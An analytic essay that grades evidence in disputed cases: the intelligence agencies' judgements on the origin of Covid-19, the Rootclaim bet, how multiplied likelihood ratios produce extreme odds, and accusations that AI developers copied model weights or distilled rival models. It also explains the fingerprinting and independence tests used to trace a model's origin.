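| Date | Body | Judgement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural exposure most likely | Low |
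| August 2021 | FBI | Laboratory-associated incident most likely | Moderate |
| August 2021 | Three agencies, including the CIA and the Department of Energy | No agreed view | None |
| February 2023 | Department of Energy | Laboratory incident more likely | Low |
| January 2025 | CIA | Research-related origin more likely | Low |
| March 2025 (press reports of a 2020 assessment) | BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service | 80–95 per cent chance of a laboratory accident | None reported |
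| June 2025 | World Health Organization's advisory group | Available evidence favours an animal source, but a laboratory leak cannot be ruled out | None |

The CIA changed its view without any new intelligence, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. William Burns, the outgoing director, had asked for the review, and his successor, John Ratcliffe, released its conclusion two days after taking office. When evidence is weak, a small change in how analysts weigh it can move them from one side of 50 per cent to the other.

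The Washington Times (2025) quoted the CIA as saying "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely than a natural origin". The CIA's sentence combined a likelihood with a confidence level, which ODNI's rules forbid. "More likely" could also mean anything from 51 per cent upwards. The agency added that both explanations remained plausible. But the Daily Mail reported in its headline that the CIA now said Covid "DID come from Chinese lab", which Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, called a misrepresentation.

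The BND's figure is much more definite, but the agency has not published its evidence. The WHO group did publish its reasoning, and said China had not supplied the information needed to investigate a laboratory leak, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and details of the laboratories' work and safety. One member resigned before the report came out, and three others asked the group to remove their names.

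American officials have since made stronger statements than the agencies did. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin of the virus. In June 2026, ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) described research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology as "widely viewed as the source" of an accidental leak. Neither statement gives a likelihood or a confidence level, and "widely viewed" describes opinion rather than evidence.

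That month Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, released hundreds of pages of documents, including a May 2020 report from the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to US Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, the report identified four conditions for a laboratory origin: a closely related virus, a method for modifying coronaviruses, experiments involving the virus's human receptor, and safety failures or accidents. The report found that the institute had the necessary capabilities, but it did not conclude that a leak had happened. US Right to Know, which campaigns for the release of such records, also reported that the assessment did not reach that conclusion.

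Gabbard also accused Anthony Fauci, a former head of the US infectious disease institute, of steering the agencies away from the leak theory. The released files include ODNI's *Document Index* (2026), which lists a July 2021 email about Fauci's recommendations. In another email from that month, an official discussing possible reviewers for the assessment wrote "Not Fauci". IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* reports that Fauci has denied that his agency funded gain-of-function research, as federal rules define it, in Wuhan. Even if he influenced the agencies' choice of experts, that would not show where the virus came from.

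James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on Gabbard's inquiry, made a broader accusation in May 2026. In testimony that the Republican senators Paul and Johnson (2026) forwarded to the CIA, he alleged that managers had consistently favoured a natural origin and that the agency had retaliated against analysts who disagreed. Erdman had read internal emails, but the CIA had refused to give his group other documents, so he could not establish why, in 2021, its analysts had held back from favouring a laboratory origin. If he is right about the pressure, several agencies' judgements may share a bias, and treating them as independent would be misleading.

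### Why the dispute persists

ODNI's assessment attributes the disagreement partly to the "lack of diagnosticity" of the evidence. In June 2021 analysts from across the agencies spent two days on an ACH exercise. They found most of the reporting consistent with both explanations and did not believe the reporting that contradicted one or the other, so the matrix could not rank the two explanations.

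The Covid-19 outbreak began in Wuhan, which has a leading coronavirus laboratory whose researchers collected samples in distant regions. But Wuhan's markets also sold live mammals that can catch such viruses. The closest known relatives of the virus came from Yunnan, far from Wuhan, which might suggest that researchers had brought it to the city. However, the closest known bat relative of the first SARS virus also came from Yunnan, and the first detected human outbreak of SARS was hundreds of kilometres away, in Guangdong.

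The agencies judged reports that several Wuhan researchers fell ill in autumn 2019 to be inconclusive, because the symptoms also fitted other illnesses. Some analysts who favoured a natural origin gave weight to signs that the institute did not know about the virus before the outbreak. But a researcher could have caught it without noticing, so these signs are weaker evidence against an unnoticed accident than against one the institute knew about. The lack of an identified animal source fits a leak, but investigators have also failed to find the source of some natural outbreaks, and farmed animals are often slaughtered before anyone tests them.

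A map of the victims' locations settled the argument over Sverdlovsk. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so each location pointed to the source. Researchers have tried the same approach with Covid-19. In 2022 Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people who had fallen ill in December 2019 and found that they clustered around the Huanan seafood market. But Covid-19 does spread between people, often without symptoms, and it had probably been circulating since November or earlier, so the map may show where it first spread widely rather than where it first infected someone. Chinese officials had also included a link to the market in their early definition of a case, which could have biased the search. Worobey's team replied that patients with no known link to the market lived near it too.

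ODNI thought that finding the specific route by which the virus passed from an animal to a person could settle the question. So could proof that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus, or one more than 99 per cent similar, before the outbreak. The closest relative known in 2021 was about 96 per cent similar. China could probably help with both, but it restricted the WHO's access to sites and rejected a plan for further study of its laboratories.

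This obstruction is only weak evidence of a leak. The agencies attributed it partly to China's own uncertainty about what an investigation would find, and partly to frustration at the political pressure. A government that did not know the answer might behave in much the same way whether or not a leak had happened. China also resisted inquiries into its wildlife trade, which would be embarrassing if the virus came from a market.

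American secrecy adds to the problem. In June 2026 ODNI (2026) released two more documents to US Right to Know, including a 2025 update of its assessment, but seven other agencies or departments withheld parts of them. Outsiders still cannot fully check why the FBI has moderate confidence in a laboratory incident while others have low confidence in the opposite view.

### The Rootclaim debate

Rootclaim, a website founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, publishes probability estimates for disputed events. It put the chance that Covid-19 came from a laboratory leak at 89 per cent. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on the result, and Peter Miller, who had studied the subject in his spare time, accepted.

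They debated for about 15 hours over three sessions. The judges were Will Van Treuren, who has a doctorate in microbiology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician. In February 2024 both decided in favour of a natural origin, and Miller won the money. Rootclaim accepted that it had lost but still disagreed with the judges' conclusion.

Wilf's case began with the coincidence that the pandemic started near the institute. He also pointed to the furin cleavage site, which helps the virus infect cells and was not known in any close relative. In 2018 American researchers and the institute had sought funding for a project that included inserting such sites into coronaviruses, but the funder turned them down. Miller relied mainly on the Huanan market, where the first known cluster of cases appeared. He argued that if the virus had leaked from a laboratory, there was only about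 a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would first show up there, in a city of some 12 million people. Wilf thought this figure was far too low, because any respiratory virus can spread easily in a crowded indoor market.

The blogger Scott Alexander compared six estimates from people who had heard much the same evidence: the two debaters, the two judges and two observers, one of them Alexander himself. The highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 10²³. Miller's was the most extreme, and Alexander suspected that Miller was not entirely serious. Without Miller's estimate, the others still differed by a factor of about ten million. Without Wilf's as well, the remaining four differed by a factor of about 50.

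### How multiplication produces extreme results

Small errors in likelihood ratios can produce differences like these. Suppose ten facts have no bearing on the origin, so each has a true ratio of 1. Someone who leans slightly towards a leak might give each a ratio of 2. Starting from even odds, that person ends up at 1,024 to 1 in favour of a leak. Someone who leans the other way might give each a ratio of 1/2 and end up at 1,024 to 1 against. The two people differ by a factor of four on each fact and about a million overall.

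Multiplying also assumes that each ratio has been adjusted for the facts already counted. The first known cluster was at the market, many early patients lived near it, and investigators found traces of the virus on its stalls. A large outbreak at the market would lead to nearby cases and contaminated stalls however the virus got there, so the second and third facts add less evidence once the first is known. Giving all three facts a ratio of 20 in favour of a natural origin produces a total of 8,000. If the second and third ratios should be only 2, the total is 80. People arguing for a laboratory origin can make the same mistake by counting the furin cleavage site and its unusual genetic sequence as two independent pieces of evidence, when both belong to the same short insertion.

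Even the Sverdlovsk map would give absurd odds if someone treated the patients as independent. If each victim of infected meat had a 30 per cent chance of being in the strip during the day, the chance that at least 60 out of 66 would be there is about 1 in 2 trillion trillion. Nobody can justify odds that extreme, because 18 of the 77 patients worked at the same ceramics factory, and one bad delivery of meat could have infected them all. The map is still very strong evidence, because infected meat does not explain why the strip and the line of villages followed the wind.

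A single ratio can also be too extreme because it leaves out the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Take Miller's 1 in 10,000. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that he misunderstood how the virus spread or how doctors looked for cases, and that in this event a leak would have a 20 per cent chance of first appearing at the market. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.01

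or about 1 in 100. A small doubt about the model has made the evidence about 100 times weaker. The same correction applies to Wilf's figures for the furin cleavage site, since biologists know only a fraction of the coronaviruses in nature and may have misjudged how rare the feature is.

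## Accusations of copied weights that outsiders could test

The calculations for the invented laboratory started from a 2 per cent chance that someone had stolen its weights, and there is little public evidence for choosing a better figure. As of December 2026, no developer, court or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a closed frontier model, meaning a leading model whose weights the developer does not let outsiders download.

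### The record so far

In the two best-known leaks, the developer had already shared the weights. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model.

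Intruders have stolen models from a smaller company, NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and pictures. In October 2022 it announced a breach of its code repositories, and its image models were soon circulating online. They were modified versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download, so this was not the theft of a frontier model.

Linwei Ding's conviction concerned Google's chips and the software that links them into supercomputers, not model weights, but the case shows how slowly even a well-defended company can notice a theft. According to prosecutors, Ding began in May 2022 to paste text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turn the notes into PDFs and upload them to a personal account. Google found those uploads about 19 months after they began, once it had learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head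 of a start-up.

The LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI cases became public because someone posted the files. A thief who wanted to use a model would keep quiet, and the victim might never notice the theft or might hide it to avoid alarming customers and investors. Suppose victims notice 30 per cent of such thefts and one in five of those becomes public, so that outsiders hear of 6 per cent. If ten thefts had happened, there would still be a 54 per cent chance that none had become public. With 50 thefts, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. On these guesses, the absence of public cases is evidence against dozens of such thefts but hardly helps distinguish between none and ten.

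There are also reasons to think that such thefts are rare. Few companies have frontier models, and the files are very large. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that already had a rival's weights could question its own copy as often as it liked, so it would have less need for distillation attacks. This is only weak evidence that thefts are rare, because a foreign intelligence service might steal weights and not share them with companies. For a rumour about one particular laboratory, a prior from a fraction of 1 per cent to about 5 per cent seems defensible, and an analyst should try both ends of that range.

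### Llama3-V and the bamboo strips

Outsiders can test an accusation of copied weights when the accused model is public. In late May 2024, two Stanford students and a collaborator released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They said it had cost less than $500 to train and performed almost as well as the best commercial models.

Within days, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub pointed out that Llama3-V closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing company ModelBest had released earlier the same month. The two models' code was nearly the same apart from some changed names. Llama3-V's weights ran in MiniCPM's code once someone had renamed the parts, and they behaved like MiniCPM's weights with a little random noise added. The students at first said they had borrowed only MiniCPM's tokenizer, which splits text into the short pieces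 (tokens) a model reads.

The MiniCPM team then tried something that the students could not have prepared for. Tsinghua owns a collection of bamboo strips with writing from more than 2,000 years ago. The team had scanned strips, labelled the characters by hand and included them in MiniCPM's training, but had not published the data. Llama3-V could read these characters too, and it often made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. (Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, describe the characters as oracle bone inscriptions, but the team itself said that they came from the bamboo strips.)

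This was much stronger evidence of copying than the similar code, since programmers often reuse public code for legitimate reasons. An independent team would have had no labelled strips to train on. The shared mistakes were especially strong evidence, because accuracy can explain why two models give the same correct answer but not why they give the same wrong one. Distillation was also an unlikely explanation, because the students would have needed a large set of similar images to show to MiniCPM.

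In early June the two Stanford students apologised, said their collaborator had written the code, and withdrew the model. This confirmed the copying. The students' offence was presenting MiniCPM as their own work. They did not steal a secret file, because anyone could download the model.

Other developers could deliberately set the same trap by teaching a model a harmless fact that appears nowhere else, as mapmakers have added invented streets to catch copyists. Zhang and Goldstein object that such a test depends heavily on the chosen questions, some of which only the developer knows. They also cite research showing that models of different origins often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions, so ordinary similarities are weak evidence of copying.

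### Pangu Pro and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The model is a mixture of experts (MoE), a design with many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. Four days later a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of deriving the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, a public model from its Chinese rival Alibaba. Zhang (2025) reported in TMTPost that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full accusation and lists six names, with "Honest AGI Community" as the only affiliation.

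Each layer of a language model contains four large tables of numbers that control attention, the process by which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers vary, and traced how it changed from the first layer to the last, giving four curves for each model. They rescaled the curves to have the same average and spread, so that only their shapes mattered, and then calculated the correlation between the curves of two models.

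For Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, where 1 means identical shapes. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Models with a documented parent had curves much like the parent's. One of these models was a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made by "upcycling", using an ordinary model's weights to start a larger one. Yoon and colleagues believed that Huawei had done the same with Qwen. According to Zhang's article, they also mentioned a leftover line in Huawei's code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

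Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also said that it had followed the relevant standards when referring to other open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That would explain the copyright line, since people who reuse open-source code normally have to keep such notices. The line is therefore good evidence that Huawei used some of Qwen's code, but weak evidence that it used Qwen's weights.

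HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Critics online objected that unrelated models could also score highly on this measure. That is plausible, because each curve has only a few dozen points, and two curves that both rise steadily with depth will correlate even if the models are unrelated. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also warns that such statistics may produce false positives.

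However, the method does well on models whose relationships are already known. On LeaFBench, a public set of related and unrelated models, Zhang and Goldstein found that it classified 99.6 per cent of pairs correctly. It detected 99.2 per cent of related pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated ones. But HonestAGI compared Pangu with eleven other models. With a 1 per cent risk of a false match each time, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent.

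A few days after the paper appeared, someone who claimed to have worked on Pangu posted a long anonymous letter on GitHub. The writer alleged that a group within the laboratory had retrained Qwen models and presented them as Huawei's own, including an earlier Pangu model with 135 billion parameters. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarised a press report that described the writer as a former employee. The letter deserves an F3 on the Admiralty Code, because outsiders could not check the writer's identity. It contained claims that the paper did not, which suggests some independent knowledge, but the writer had probably read the paper and might have known its authors.

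An analyst can still make a rough estimate, starting from an assumed 5 per cent chance that a large company secretly reused a rival's weights after saying it had trained a model from scratch. The LeaFBench results imply a likelihood ratio of about 99 for a match, but 20 seems more realistic after allowing for the eleven comparisons and doubts about the method. That raises the probability to about 51 per cent. The letter should raise it slightly, and Huawei's specific denial should lower it slightly. The accusation against Huawei is therefore about as likely to be true as false, though this estimate deserves low confidence.

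Alibaba does not appear to have pursued the matter in public, and no court has ruled on it. Zhang and Goldstein compared Pangu with 24 other models using a stronger test, and still listed it as a model "of unclear origin" in the February 2026 version of their paper.

### Comparing weights directly

Researchers use the term "model fingerprinting" for methods like HonestAGI's. The obvious way to compare two models is to subtract one set of weights from the other, which works if the copyist has changed little. But anyone can reorder the units in a layer, like rows in a spreadsheet, without changing the model's answers, and the two files would then look completely different. A good fingerprint must stay the same after changes like these.

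Zeng and colleagues' method, AWM, first finds the tokens that are in both models' vocabularies. Each model stores every token as a long list of numbers, and AWM searches for the reordering of those numbers that best lines up the two models' lists. It then undoes that reordering in two of the attention tables in each layer and measures how similar the tables are, using a formula unaffected by rotation and scaling. The final score is the average across the layers.

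The method separated 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated pairs without a mistake. Some of the related models had gone through up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. But a method with a true false-positive rate of about 3 per cent could still produce no false alarms in 90 pairs, so it needs a larger test before anyone relies on it for a serious accusation.

In *Spanner* (November 2026), Ritch published a method that also works when the two models have different tokenizers. It detected 82 of 83 known parent–child pairs (98.8 per cent) at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated pairs from different developers. When Ritch also counted unrelated models from the same developer, the detection rate fell to 94 per cent. He then checked 101 public models against the parents named on Hugging Face and found two that did not match at all. He also believes one of the "related"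 pairs in Zeng and colleagues' collection is mislabelled. Published error rates can therefore partly reflect labelling mistakes.

### Testing for independent training

A similarity score does not show how often two unrelated models would score as high by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate that probability exactly. Training starts from random numbers, so the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. If the developer had started with the units in a different order, the same training would have produced the same model with its units in that order.

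The tester measures the similarity between the developer's model and the suspect, then shuffles the units of the developer's model at random 99 times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If the two models had separate random starts, the original order is no more likely than any of the shuffled ones to give the best match, so it has only a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. If the original order does give the best match, the result therefore has a p-value of 0.01.

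A faster version matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same order. It can produce far smaller p-values. Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models, Zhu and colleagues identified all 69 that were related. One of the related models had been further trained on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train its parent. They also confirmed that Miqu descends from Meta's Llama 2, as Mensch had said, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

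The false-positive rate holds regardless of what data the two developers used or how the suspect's developer trained the model. But a copyist can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units after copying. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, which matches two sets of internal signals that any such shuffle must reorder in the same way. It still detected copies after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. The second test has no exact guarantee, but its results behaved as p-values should across 141 pairs of unrelated models.

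Zhang and Goldstein's test also gives p-values, and it classified every pair in LeaFBench correctly. In one experiment they replaced a small Qwen model's tokenizer and trained the model on 12 billion more tokens, and the p-value was still about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. A p-value that small rules out coincidence, but the chance of a mistaken accusation is much higher than the p-value, because someone may have mislabelled a file or misunderstood how a model was built.

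A tiny p-value shows that two models share an origin, but it doesn't show which came first or whether the copying broke any rules. Two companies that each build on Llama will produce related models. Mistral's use of Llama 2 for Miqu was not evidence of theft.

These methods trace a model's random starting point, not its training data. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random starts and two sets of data. Models matched only when they shared a random start, whether or not they shared data. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that even an untrained model is biased towards certain tokens, depending on its random start. One such model, with a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, predicted the same token for about 10 per cent of random inputs. They report that traces of these biases last throughout training. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026),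 in *SeedPrints*, use them as a fingerprint. They warn that most earlier methods were tested on models with only light further training, which makes detection easier and may create "a false sense of safety".

### Judging by outputs alone

Many suspect models are available only as a paid service, so testers can see their answers but not their weights. One output-based method, PhyloLM, gives two models the same prompts many times and compares how often each produces particular short continuations. In Ritch's comparison, with the false-positive rate set at 1 per cent, PhyloLM identified 66.3 per cent of parent–child pairs and his own method identified 98.8 per cent. PhyloLM also rated unrelated models from the same developer as more alike than unrelated models from different developers, presumably because a developer tends to reuse its data and training methods.

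*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that checks whether a service is running the model it claims to run, using only the first token of each answer. When the test is set so that both error rates are equal, it wrongly rejects 7.3 per cent of genuine matches and wrongly accepts 7.3 per cent of false ones. The paper also reports that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, gave answers indistinguishable from those of a public Qwen model. It presents this as a statistical result, not a claim about intent, and discusses innocent explanations.

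Distillation is a particular problem for output tests because it makes a model's answers more like its teacher's. In *TokenPrint* (2026), an ordinary Llama model's preferred first token matched a DeepSeek model's 69 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a similar Llama model that DeepSeek had trained by distillation. But a Qwen model outside the distilled group matched 86 per cent of the time, so a high score alone does not establish distillation, let alone copied weights.

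The base rate matters here too. If 100 of 10,000 tested models were copies, a test that wrongly classified 7.3 per cent of both copies and non-copies would flag 93 copies and 723 non-copies, so only 11 per cent of its matches would be correct. A test with Ritch's published rates would flag 99 of each. Output tests can therefore suggest which models to examine more closely, but a match found by searching thousands of models needs confirmation from the weights.

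| Method | What the tester needs | Published result | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM (Zeng and colleagues) | Both sets of weights | No errors on 150 pairs | Needs models with the same tokenizer, according to Ritch |
| Spanner (Ritch) | Both sets of weights | Finds 98.8% of parent–child pairs at 1% false positives | Long further training |
| Exact independence test (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights, same design | Finds all 69 related pairs among 210 | Shuffled units |
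| MDIR (Zhang and Goldstein) | Both sets of weights | No errors on LeaFBench | Some combinations of disguises |
| PhyloLM, as tested by Ritch | Outputs | Finds 66.3% of parent–child pairs at 1% false positives | Distillation and shared habits |
| Single-token test (*One Token Is Enough*) | Outputs | 7.3% error in each direction | Heavy further training |

### How copies become unrecognisable

Further training gradually hides a model's origin. On Ritch's scale, 0 means that two models are essentially the same and about 1.57 means that they are unrelated. The median distance from the parent model was 0.14 for lightly retrained models and 1.44 for models whose developers had continued the main stage of training. Two models that Meta made by cutting parts out of a larger one and then distilling were at 1.565, almost indistinguishable from unrelated models.

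However, the methods do not all fail on the same models. Ritch missed only one parent–child pair, Llama 3.1-8B and the smaller Llama 3.2-1B, which Meta made by this combination of cutting and distilling. AWM, MDIR and Zhu and colleagues' second test all detected it. An investigator should therefore run several methods and not treat one negative result as proof of independence.

Output tests can fail for the same reason. The single-token test placed an Nvidia model closer to Qwen than to Llama, although Nvidia had openly built it from Llama. Zeng and colleagues add that even changing a service's standing instructions can disrupt some output fingerprints.

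But crude disguises tend to ruin the stolen model. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the part of a small Qwen model that represents tokens. When the noise was as large as the original numbers, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 50 per cent to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Their measure of similarity to the original was still above 99 per cent of its maximum. A skilled copyist would make subtler changes, and Ritch did not test his method against attempts to hide a model's origin.

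### When there is nothing to test

Llama3-V and Pangu Pro were unusually easy to investigate because anyone could download both the accused model and the supposed original. If someone published a model based on stolen closed weights, only the owner could compare the two, and everyone else would have to trust the result. The owner could let an independent auditor run the comparison and publish the p-value without revealing the weights.

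If the thief offered the model only as a service, investigators would have to rely on its outputs, which might not distinguish a stolen copy from a distilled one. The thief could also distil the stolen model into a new one, trained from random initial weights, and publish that. In Ritch's data, distilled models were as far from their teachers as unrelated models were from each other.

If the thief uses the weights only in private, outsiders have nothing to test, and any evidence would have to come from the owner's records or from someone who knew of the theft.

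## The accusation that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's outputs

Moonshot AI published the weights of its K3 model in late July 2026, but people who downloaded them could not tell whether the company had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. Fingerprinting could not settle the question because it traces a model's random starting point, which distillation (training on another model's outputs) does not copy. The evidence had to come from Anthropic's customer records and whatever the US government knew, and it came out in stages between February and September.

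The accusation includes two claims that need separate grades, because the broad one can be true even if the narrow one is false. The broad claim is that Moonshot collected Claude's answers to train its own models. The narrow claim, which Michael Kratsios made on 22 July, is that Moonshot used Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to develop K3.

### February: Anthropic's customer records

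Anthropic made the broad claim on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek, for a total of over 16 million. The Moonshot exchanges came through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed these exchanges to Moonshot because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic had "high confidence" in all three attributions and wrote that industry partners had seen the same activity "in some cases", but did not say which.

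Outsiders could check almost none of this. The post contained totals, descriptions of methods and an approximate version of one prompt, but no account records. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Some of the traffic might have been innocent. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so even a Moonshot engineer who only wanted help with a program would have needed a reseller, whose accounts might well have been fraudulent. Developers also run rival models through large sets of test questions to compare them with their own. Anthropic argued that distillation looks different from normal use because coordinated accounts send similar prompts tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability. Large-scale testing can look like that too. But Moonshot also tried to reconstruct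 Claude's reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. These are valuable for training another model and much less useful to an ordinary customer.

Anthropic deserves a B as a source on its own logs, because it has direct access to them but also a commercial interest in the conclusion. The report was a 3 (possibly true), because nobody outside Anthropic had confirmed the part about Moonshot.

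In an April memo, the White House said the government "has information indicating" that entities, mainly Chinese, were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". The State Department then accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had named the same three in February, so the cable may have added little to Anthropic's report.

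### July: Fable and the 15-day objection

Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July and claimed it performed "competitively" with Fable. A week later, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a special platform for large-scale distillation and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad, according to Chow.

Kratsios was passing on information from sources he did not describe, so those sources rated an F regardless of his own rank. The narrow claim was consistent with what Anthropic had alleged about Moonshot's earlier conduct, which made it a 3, so its starting rating was F3.

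Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness World Record (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, also doubted the timeline. But Fable had already been released before it returned on 1 July.

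| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends Fable for all users |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 15 July | Moonshot launches K3 |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot |
| Late July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |

The first date comes from a notice Anthropic wrote for Claude, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms the next two. Anthropic had suspended Fable for everyone because the order covered foreign nationals and the company could not check users' nationality in real time.

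The two releases were 36 days apart, not 15. Customers could use Fable for only about 17 of those days, but Moonshot could have kept training on saved answers during the suspension. Three days in June would have been enough to collect a useful number of answers. According to figures Anthropic published in September, Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude between May and July, or about 750,000 in three days. For comparison, DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had made its small distilled models by training existing models on about 800,000 examples.

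The objection also rests on a misunderstanding of how distillation usually works. Developers first train a large model on general text, often for months, and then train it for a shorter time on selected examples, which normally include any distilled answers. Moonshot could therefore have added some of Fable's answers near the end of training, without having to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in two weeks, or even in five. Anthropic had reported in February that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That shows how fast a company can start collecting answers, but not how fast it can use them in a finished product.

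Still, the short interval is evidence against the idea that K3 got most of its ability from Fable. Moonshot would have needed time to filter any answers it collected, train on them and test the result, and most of K3 must have existed before 9 June.

Xian's reply, taken literally, did not deny that Moonshot had used answers from Fable or older Claude models. But it was an employee's joke, not a company statement, so the omission means little. Other critics called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. The copyright argument concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether Moonshot did it.

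### The agencies' advisory of 8 September

The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies in their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote it mainly to help American developers defend themselves, and much of the summary is advice on detecting suspicious accounts and sharing information.

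The agencies stated that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, but the entry on Moonshot gives no likelihood or level of confidence for this claim. They did use "likely" when they said the Chinese government was aware of the campaigns. "Significant" could mean thousands of exchanges or millions.

They also asserted that distillation was the "core" of the companies' development strategy, not merely a supplement. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because a company can collect many answers and find that they improve its model only slightly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out in October that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had measured how much Chinese AI development depends on distillation.

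To support the accusation against Moonshot, the entry lists 18 names of American models and the skills that the company supposedly copied. Two of the names, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, refer to the same model. OpenAI released another, GPT-oss-20b, for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need a fraudulent account to use it. The list also includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020. It looks as if someone combined labels from several sets of records without tidying them up.

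The dates in the entry on DeepSeek are a bigger problem. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models came out. Claude 3.7 was released in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, all three after the period the agencies gave.

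Part of this has a fairly innocent explanation. DeepSeek kept updating its models under the same names, with a new R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 until December. If the agencies meant every version of R1 and V3, DeepSeek could have used the later American models. The entry on MiniMax supports this reading. It lists Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, as a source for M2, which MiniMax released in October and updated in December. But this does not explain how DeepSeek could have distilled Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The drafters may have attached a list of every model DeepSeek had ever queried to a description of an earlier campaign, or they may have made a mistake.

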